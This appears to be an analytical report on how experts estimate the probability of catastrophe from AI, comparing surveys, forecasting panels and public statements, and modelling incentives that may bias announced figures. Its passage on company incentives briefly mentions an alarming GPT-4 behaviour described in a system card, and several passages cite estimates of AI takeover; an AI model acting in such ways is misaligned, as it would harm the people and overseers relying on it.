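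*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the answers to this question. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

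| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 2,052, of whom AI Impacts analysed 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled while the mean rose only slightly. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median a long way. When AI Impacts combined all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

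The researchers' answers also varied widely around the median. About a quarter gave 25% or more and another quarter gave 1% or less, according to the quartiles that Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports for what appears to be the same survey.

AI Impacts randomly gave researchers one of three versions of the question, to check whether the wording mattered. In 2023, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for the version that asked only about the next 100 years, so researchers apparently expected most of the danger to come within a century.

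Wording mattered far more when AI Impacts asked when advanced AI would arrive. In 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, though the two questions sound much alike. These dates don't show whether researchers think the machines will be safe, but expected timing does affect the probability of catastrophe by a given year. A researcher who expects such machines in 2098 and thinks they will be disastrous will give a low probability if the question ends in 2070.

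### Who answers, and what they mean

About nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't answer. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate the profession's concern. AI Impacts argues in its methods *FAQ* that this had little effect in 2023. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not its risks, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

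The last check is good evidence that people devoted to AI safety didn't produce the 5% median, but weaker evidence about researchers who ignored the invitation. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents didn't take part for reasons related to their opinions. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

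Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed the question. AI Impacts acknowledges another concern, that people unused to probabilities may say 5% when they mean something extremely unlikely. For example, a researcher who thinks extinction is a remote possibility might hesitate to write 0.01% and choose a small round number instead.

Surveys that don't ask for a probability can leave a very different impression. In an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, Portfolio reports. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone can see a 10% chance of eventual disaster and still worry more about misinformation now. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years.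 According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% called this "very plausible", which doesn't correspond to a specific percentage.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asks more narrowly defined questions. Its standing panel, LEAP, includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting other events. The 277 experts who answered one of its surveys in 2025 were computer scientists, industry employees, economists and staff at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

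In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

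The institute had asked about the same kind of catastrophe in a 2022 tournament, without specifying how fast AI would progress. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered. The table shows the median probability that AI causes such a catastrophe by each date.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
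| Tournament experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The panel's 10% estimate applies only if progress is rapid. An expert who thought rapid progress had a 25% chance, and expected slow progress otherwise, would combine that 10% with the 2% estimate for slow progress to get an overall probability of 4%.

Oddly, the tournament's experts gave a higher figure for 2100 than the panel's experts did for a world of rapid progress. This is most likely because the institute asked different people. Forecasts also differed widely between groups within the tournament, where the experts' median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which the institute defined as a population below 5,000, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

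Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward the forecaster, so for these questions the tournament rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. That gave them a reason to think carefully, but it didn't directly reward them for being right about 2100.

These figures also measure something different from those in the AI Impacts survey. If AI permanently took control of the world without killing many people, AI Impacts would count it as a catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute wouldn't. If AI killed 15% of humanity and the rest recovered, only the institute would count it.

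### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Stated probabilities are much higher for less severe events. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another survey with a fairly low bar for catastrophe, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The ratings were anonymous, and experts could see their colleagues' reasoning before revising them, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They thought that, without new safeguards, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

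Definitions don't explain all of the difference between these surveys. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks surely overlap, so the figure would be lower. But the institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of their event by 2031, even though it required only 50 deaths or the same financial loss. The institute asked about a single event, while the 272 experts could count losses from gradual harms such as unemployment. They may also have been more worried.

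### Researchers who study the risk

People who specialise in AI safety usually give higher probabilities of catastrophe than other AI researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study them. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

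Even specialists' answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 AI safety and governance researchers to take part in August 2020, and 75 answered. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The definition included both extinction and futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

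For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and published the 44 responses after removing the names. One question asked how likely it was that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

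Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff are unusually pessimistic. MIRI staff made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer, compared with 2% in the earlier survey. But the median was 26% among those who named a different employer, so the larger share of MIRI staff explains only a little of the gap.

The answer format may explain more of the difference between the surveys. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of percentages, with 14 choices below 10% and only two above 90%, which could suggest to respondents that low answers are normal. Bensinger let people write any number, but he also worded his question broadly. One respondent gave 50% but added that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15%.

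### Numbers that experts have announced

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, then wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This was his own estimate, not the company's, and he later said that the risk from today's models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

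Some people at OpenAI have given higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams, a staff member, put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that AI would disrupt their normal lives within a year. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports that such disruption included death, enslavement and collateral damage. Christiano also compared the risk of an AI takeover to a coin flip if companies developed AI as fast as possible.

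Other leaders of these companies have warned of danger without giving a probability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the times called for "extreme caution", which could fit a 2% risk or a 50% one.

Former employees of AI companies have also given estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no stated time limit. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years. These figures don't show whether people speak more freely after leaving a company. That would require comparing them with estimates each person made before leaving, for the same event and period.

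Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped pioneer the technology behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers it effectively zero, according to Field.

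Lists of such numbers can make them look more precise than the speakers intended. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a list from the campaign group PauseAI to place Hinton and Christiano at about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, at almost 100%. But Yudkowsky avoids giving a percentage. He argues that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Hinton's 10% covers only the next ten years, so it does not show that he has become more optimistic.

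### Comparing surveys with public statements

The warnings of late 2026 sound more alarming than the AI Impacts survey. Several experts gave probabilities of 10% or more within ten years, while the median researcher in the survey gave 10% with no time limit. But the researchers answered in December 2024, and AI advanced a great deal before the 2026 warnings. Many of the people who gave those warnings also work, or used to work, at the companies whose staff the survey probably under-represents.

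A 2021 comparison suggested the opposite. In a forum discussion of the *Existential risk from AI* survey results, one participant compared Bensinger's survey with roughly 15 earlier estimates, many of them public, from people at similar organisations. The survey's average was about the fourth highest, as we would expect if experts lower their numbers when speaking in public. However, three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower numbers than Bensinger's, so his survey may have been unusual. The estimates also covered different events and time limits.

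Another participant said he later noticed that he had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of advanced AI arriving soon when talking to people who might dislike high ones. He had also felt uneasy about giving his true estimates in a survey that he believed was anonymous, though he gave them anyway. As he remembered it, the survey asked about existential risk in much the same way as Bensinger's. This is one person's recollection, and the estimates he lowered in conversation concerned when AI will arrive rather than the probability of catastrophe.

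Coxon makes a similar claim about his former colleagues. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a position to know. But he was also campaigning against what the companies were doing, and he gave no private probabilities to compare with the public ones.

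A fair test of strategic bias would ask the same experts the same question at the same time, once for publication under their names and once anonymously. Otherwise, public and anonymous estimates can differ even if everyone is honest. Suppose that 50 of 100 experts privately believe the risk is 2% and the other 50 believe it is 30%, so their average is 16%. If half of the more worried group but only a tenth of the less worried group speak publicly, the public will hear from 25 experts who say 30% and five who say 2%, an average of about 25%.

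Survey respondents are also a selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave an average of 50.5% in answer to a slightly reworded question from the AI Impacts survey. The audience wasn't a sample of AI researchers, and people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Selection can also affect forecasts of when AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

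Journalists then select again, since an article about experts who think AI could kill everyone would leave out LeCun, and an estimate of "above 10%" makes a better headline than a refusal to guess. They can also change what an estimate means by altering the period it covers. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", although the article itself gave the period correctly. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) criticised the figure as unscientific and gave the deadline as 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so the new deadline would more than double the risk Hubinger described for those years.

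## Which forecaster biases apply to statements about AI catastrophe

Researchers don't appear to have asked the same AI experts for the same probability both anonymously and under their names, so nobody knows how much experts distort the probabilities they announce. But each mechanism that can distort a forecast requires certain conditions, and public statements about AI catastrophe meet only some of them.

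| Mechanism | What it needs | Does a public probability of AI catastrophe meet this? | Expected direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest for accuracy | An outcome someone can score, and a winner left to collect | Not for extinction; possibly for smaller disasters | None, or toward zero | Clear in theory, disputed in economic data |
| Attention for an extreme view | An audience that wants extreme views | Yes | Toward either extreme | Suggestive in economics, anecdotal for AI |
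| Reputation, when experts are unsure of their ability | An audience with its own opinion | Yes | Toward that opinion | Some laboratory support, anecdotal for AI |
| Reputation, when experts know their ability | An audience that treats strong views as a sign of knowledge | In some circles | Away from the audience's opinion | Mostly theory |
| Seniority, retirement or resignation | A career that candour could harm | Often | More candour, perhaps exaggeration too | Mixed in economics, anecdotal for AI |
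| Employer's interest | An employer who gains from one answer | Yes, but it is unclear which answer | Unclear | Good for stock analysts, disputed for AI companies |
| Wish to change policy | A statement that can affect decisions | Yes | Up or down, depending on the policy | Little direct evidence |
| Unequal costs of error | Errors that hurt more in one direction | Yes | Up if the expert weighs harm to society, down if she fears ridicule | Moderate in economics; climate science suggests down |
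| Overconfidence | Evidence that an expert can overrate | Yes | Wider disagreement | Good evidence of the pattern in economics, but not of its cause |

### A prize nobody can collect

A contest needs someone to score the outcome and a winner who is alive to enjoy the prize, and human extinction rules out both.

A simple scoring rule shows what happens when only survivors can settle up. Suppose an expert believes extinction has a probability p and announces r. Her employer will fine her the squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if extinction happens and 0 if it doesn't:

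expected fine = p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²

A forecaster's expected fine is smallest when she reports the probability she believes. But nobody can collect a fine after extinction, so she can ignore what she would owe if it happened. The fine she would owe if it didn't happen is smallest when she reports zero, whatever she believes. Bets have the same problem, since a person who bets on extinction can't collect if she wins.

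Some experts give deadlines, but an evaluator learns little about who was right when a decade passes without a catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts the risk over ten years at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and an evaluator initially thinks each is equally likely to be correct. If no catastrophe occurs, the evaluator should raise the first expert's chance of being correct only from 50% to 52%. If the second expert had said 70% instead, her chance of being correct would fall from 50% to 23%. Deadlines therefore discourage very high estimates more than moderately inflated ones.

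A contest could distort forecasts of smaller disasters in the usual way, because people will be around to score them. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's question about an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

### Attention comes at once

A forecaster who wants reporters to call can predict an AI catastrophe and get their attention before anyone knows whether the prediction is right. Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic drew more than 170 million views, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, and the interviews began within days. An economist who predicts an unlikely recession usually becomes famous only after it happens.

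However, the attention an alarming statement gets seems to depend on the audience's mood as well as on how frightening the message is. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's departure with earlier ones. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no public backlash against AI for his warning to build on. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, much of the public saw the turmoil there as an internal company matter. By 2026, many Americans already disliked the industry for other reasons, such as its data centers.

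The desire for attention could also push an estimate down. Journalists who want a debate need somebody who thinks the risk is zero as well as somebody who thinks it is 99%, so this desire might spread estimates out without raising the average. If editors prefer alarm to reassurance, the average would rise too. But none of this shows that anyone changed an estimate to get attention, because an expert who sincerely believes a frightening estimate and publishes it will get the same attention.

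### Conforming to whom?

In the reputation models, when nobody will see the outcome, experts who are unsure of their own ability do best by repeating what their audience already believes. Marinovic and colleagues also cite studies in which stock analysts herded more when the outlook was uncertain and when they forecast further ahead, though some of the analysts may have herded because they had little information. Few forecasts are as uncertain as the probability of an AI catastrophe, so experts may herd on it too.

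Economists in a survey have one consensus to herd toward, but AI experts have several audiences with very different opinions, so an expert who herds could give very different answers to different audiences. Suppose she privately believes the risk is 10%. Concern for her reputation would lead her to state a lower number to a university department where most people say 1%, and a higher number to safety researchers who mostly say 40%.

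Opinions about the risk seem to differ between workplaces. Coxon wrote in his resignation post, reproduced in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in what was at stake for civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well. The same probability of catastrophe could therefore sound hysterical to colleagues at OpenAI and complacent to colleagues at Anthropic.

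Some experts openly criticize people whose estimates differ from theirs. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote, collects statements of this kind. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, put the chance of doom at 70% and called people who put it below about 20% "very unreasonable". A colleague who believed 5% but wanted his good opinion would have a reason to say 20%. The same page includes a complaint that many people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers like baseball cards. If so, people may state a probability partly to show which group they belong to.

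Hinton provides the clearest sign of a gap between a private and a public number. In 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He said a figure of 10% to 20% takes account of the opinions of everyone he knows. News reports usually attribute that lower range to him.

Hinton's public estimate of 10% to 20% may not be herding. If he thinks his colleagues know things he doesn't, he should adjust his estimate toward theirs, and the result could be his honest forecast. But if he has heard their arguments and still believes the risk is above 50%, he is publicly understating it by at least 30 percentage points. His remarks fit both explanations, and he may not have distinguished between them.

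Experts who know their own ability have the opposite incentive if their audience treats a strong opinion as a sign of knowledge. Prendergast and Stole's model predicts that such experts will later be reluctant to change their minds. Yet in 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his probability of AI catastrophe above 80% and said it had been about 20% two years earlier. He evidently didn't mind appearing to have been wrong, though AI had advanced quickly in between, and one person's revision can't refute a model.

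### Seniority, retirement and resignation

Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton retired from Google at 75 to speak more freely. An expert who leaves a company no longer has to worry about her employer's reaction, and one near the end of her career has less need to impress anyone.

Marinovic and colleagues predict that forecasts will spread out as forecasters get older, because concern for their reputations will do less to restrain their desire to win forecasting contests. Nobody can win a contest on extinction, so a retired expert might instead become more honest. But she may also have new reasons to seek attention. In Lamont's study, the economists who became boldest had founded firms bearing their own names, and an expert who leaves a laboratory to write, lecture or campaign is in a similar position. Leaving could therefore make her both more candid and more likely to exaggerate.

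Some experts speak out early in their careers or while still employed in the industry. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years in the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Evan Hubinger was still leading a research team at Anthropic when he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Leaving a company doesn't always make an expert's public estimate match their private one, since Hinton had already left Google when he described his two figures.

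Comparing people who have left AI companies with people who have stayed wouldn't show how much the freedom to speak affects what they say, because the most worried people are the most likely to resign over safety. Worry also affects where people choose to work. Coxon, for example, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Mediafax's *„Ne-ar putea elimina pe toți până la sfârșitul deceniului”*.

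Researchers who resign can still gain from a higher company valuation if they keep their shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any equity. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their shares.

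Coxon gave up money, which makes it hard to believe that he was advertising Anthropic. But he still owns equity in OpenAI, which could gain value if his warning made AI look powerful and lose value if it led to restrictions. His sacrifice is also better evidence that he was afraid than that any particular probability was accurate, since a frightened person can still exaggerate.

Contracts could bias public estimates as much as shares do. If a departing researcher would lose her equity for criticising the company, she has a reason to keep quiet or understate the risk. The public would then hear mainly from people who had no such agreement or who cared enough to give up their equity. Even if they were all honest, their average estimate of the risk would probably be higher than the average among everyone who had left.

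### What AI companies gain and lose from talk of danger

A stock analyst's employer usually gains from optimistic forecasts. It is much less clear whether an AI company would prefer its staff to state a high or a low probability of catastrophe, and people who have studied the industry disagree.

Some critics think frightening claims work as advertising. *Quanta Magazine* (2026) discusses an alarming story about GPT-4 from its system card, a document in which OpenAI describes the model's training and failures. The card left out the human prompts and interventions that helped produce the behaviour it described. *Quanta* suggests that companies, which publish these documents voluntarily, may make a product sound scary because awe is good publicity. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calls such warnings unsubstantiated claims of power, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI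 companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks they distract from the environmental damage and labour exploitation she blames on the companies.

An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that calling AI dangerous also has a political benefit, because it helps keep regulators away and gives large companies more control over the technology. This could work if frightened politicians left decisions to the few firms that claimed to understand the danger, but politicians might also ban the product.

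In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported that several AI chief executives were privately nervous about a movement to ban AI. A poll at the time found that only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, complained that the executives were terrifying the public. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence. Public estimates might also create legal risks, since a person harmed by a company's product could tell a court that the company's own staff had expected a disaster.

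Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has recently asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* contrasts this with his earlier statements. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. He made the 2015 remark before OpenAI had a product to advertise, but a founder looking for money and recruits can also gain from describing a great danger. His change of tone is consistent with OpenAI now having more to lose from regulation, but he may also have become less worried.

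Company leaders disagree in ways that don't clearly support either theory. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for slower development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have argued against broad slowdowns. If frightening people were simply a good way to sell AI, Meta and Nvidia should be doing it too. A critic could reply that Nvidia sells chips to everyone and would suffer most from a slowdown, while the leading laboratories might benefit from rules that held back their rivals. But if self-interest can explain both warnings and reassurances, it does little to predict which one a company will give.

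The reaction to Hubinger's estimate shows how little observers can infer from one statement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the estimate for either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Hubinger had also written that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe and wasn't clearly on track to find one. A company that wanted to impress investors would have little reason to add that. His own explanation, that he believes the estimate, is simpler than the marketing theory, but it doesn't establish that 10% is right.

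Staff at AI companies may also know more than outsiders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they use new models weeks before the public and see early results from future ones months ahead. Underwriters' analysts may have had a similar advantage over other analysts. Just as companies may hire the bank that already rates them most highly, people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to build it. In a book reviewed by Religion News Service, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna write that nearly all those who warn of AI doom consider AI development good on balance, and that many have built careers on it. These people may sincerely overrate the technology's power and so exaggerate its dangers without any strategic motive.

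Malmendier and Shanthikumar distinguished stock analysts' strategic bias from their sincere beliefs by comparing two messages from the same analyst. Researchers could similarly compare what one AI executive tells investors, regulators and journalists about the same risk in the same month, since sincere beliefs should change little between audiences.

### When the statement changes the outcome

An economist's growth forecast rarely affects growth. But people who announce a high probability of AI catastrophe often hope that governments will respond and make it less likely, so announcing an estimate can change how likely they should think a catastrophe is.

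Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act. Suppose also that the chance that they act is twice whatever probability she announces, up to certainty at 50%. An announcement r is accurate only if it allows for its own effect:

r = 20% − 15% × 2r

The solution is about 15.4%. If she announces this, governments have about a 31% chance of acting, and the risk is indeed 15.4%. But if she announces 50%, which she knows is false, governments will certainly act and the risk falls to 5%, about ten percentage points lower.

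This is a partisan motive, although she may have nothing to gain personally. Someone who thinks regulation would do more harm than AI has the same kind of motive to announce too low a number. A sophisticated audience would discount both, and might then ignore a third expert who was telling the truth.

Nobody could tell from the outcome that the expert had exaggerated. If governments act and no catastrophe follows, she can credit her warning, and her critics can say there was never any danger.

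A high number could also discourage people from acting. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* distinguishes a person who thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe from one who thinks it can but won't. Both may say 80%. If listeners assume that everyone means the first, they may give up, which could make the catastrophe more likely. An expert who wanted action might therefore have a reason to announce a lower number. Experts could avoid much of this confusion by giving one probability for a world that responds and another for a world that doesn't. Marcus Williams of OpenAI partly did this when he gave a figure for a world that doesn't respond.

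Advocacy groups have an interest in which experts the public hears. Pirate Wires reported, according to Asianet Newsable, that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence helped arrange Coxon's media appearances. The firm's clients have included Yudkowsky, and it has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Pirate Wires relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email seeking to book an interview for Coxon. Coxon answered "Not at all" when a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

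If the report is accurate, that answer was misleading, and Coxon's rise was less spontaneous than it looked. But a publicist can spread a sincere warning as easily as an insincere one, and the report doesn't claim that Coxon invented his fears. Evidence about money would be more useful if it showed that an expert's funding depended on how high a probability she gave, since a grant to someone who was already worried could keep her in the debate without changing her estimate.

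### Missed disasters and false alarms

If an expert understates the risk of extinction and governments fail to prevent it, the loss is far greater than the harm from an unnecessary precaution. This seems to justify overstating the risk. Under the formula from the rain forecasts, an expert who treats a missed disaster as four times as bad as a false alarm multiplies her honest odds by four, which raises a 5% probability to about 17%.

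But listeners can weigh the consequences for themselves, as they can with the chance of rain. Yudkowsky and his co-author argue that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the field. An expert who agrees, and who believes the chance is 5%, has no need to say 17% unless she expects listeners to ignore small numbers.

A researcher's stated probability of AI catastrophe may alarm listeners more than she intends. Axios observes that people in an AI lab may say 10% to mean that they are deeply uncertain about a new technology, but most people would never board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. A researcher who realises this might publicly state a lower probability than she believes, to avoid causing panic.

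Concern for her own reputation also gives an expert a reason to state a lower number. Critics can call her an alarmist every year if she says 20% and nothing happens, but nobody will be left to blame her if she says 1% and everyone dies. The Weather Channel had the opposite incentive, to overstate the chance of rain, because viewers who got wet could complain. An expert who believes the probability is 5%, but fears ridicule four times as much as being caught unprepared, would state about 1.3%.

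Climate science offers some evidence that scientists tend to understate the dangers they warn about. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared past projections with what later happened, drawing mainly on reviews of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year, partly because ice in Greenland and Antarctica was melting faster than expected. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models had projected. The panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

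Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They also suggest that scientists fear attacks from people who deny that humans are changing the climate. Only the second explanation involves strategic bias, because a scientist who fears attack publishes a milder forecast than she believes, while one who demands more evidence for bad news still reports what she believes, though she may be mistaken.

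The pattern has exceptions. The IPCC's first report overestimated the rises in temperature and sea level. Later temperature projections were about right, and the IPCC's statements about hurricanes were slightly stronger than those of another group of experts. The reviews also relied on much of the same data, so they aren't independent confirmations of the pattern, and a single surprise about melting ice accounts for part of the error in sea level. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, rejected the much stronger claim that scientists had completely underestimated climate change. In comments on a *New York Times* article, published by Science Feedback, he said their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

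The climate record is strongest as evidence that large scientific assessments don't inevitably exaggerate, even when their authors are worried and want governments to act. It is weaker evidence about an individual who posts a number online. Many authors have to agree on an IPCC report, which probably removes the most dramatic claims, and they risk embarrassment if later measurements contradict it. The climatologist Stephen Schneider, whom Brysse and colleagues quote, said that scientists who speak to the media feel pressure to offer frightening scenarios and leave out their doubts to get coverage, although he hoped they could be both effective and honest.

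AI researchers share the academic habit of restraint to some extent. Coxon's claim that senior people word their public statements carefully but express fear in private would be consistent with that habit, as would Hinton's preference for 10% to 20%. An anonymous survey about AI removes the fear of ridicule but doesn't change the habit, so it might correct only part of an understatement.

### Errors that don't cancel

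When half the economists in a survey exaggerate upwards and half exaggerate downwards, the average can still be right, because a growth forecast can be a point too high as easily as a point too low. But a small probability can be overstated by much more than it can be understated, because it cannot go below zero.

Suppose every expert believes the risk is 5%. In public, half of them multiply this by four and the other half divide it by four, so they announce 20% and 1.25%. The two distortions are equal in proportion, but the average is 10.6%, more than double what anyone believes. The average would be 5% only if four experts understated the risk for every one who overstated it.

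One extreme forecast can have a large effect on the average. If 100 experts believe the risk is 1% and one of them announces 99%, the average almost doubles, to 1.98%. If that expert announced 0% instead, the average would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Exaggerating to get attention can therefore raise the average even if equal numbers of optimists and pessimists do it.

Other ways of averaging help only in some cases. The geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes the appropriate root, gives the correct 5% when half the experts announce 20% and half announce 1.25%. But if four in five announce 1.25% and the rest announce 20%, the geometric mean falls to 2.2% and the median to 1.25%, while the ordinary average is 5%. To choose the right method, a researcher would have to know how many experts shaded their numbers up and how many shaded them down.

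Honest mistakes also spread forecasts apart. Economic forecasters put too much weight on their own evidence even though they regularly learn how wrong they were. AI experts get no such feedback about extinction, so overconfidence could easily spread their estimates as widely as strategic exaggeration would. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the mean estimate was well above the median. Strategic exaggeration could produce that gap, but so could overconfidence or sincere disagreement.
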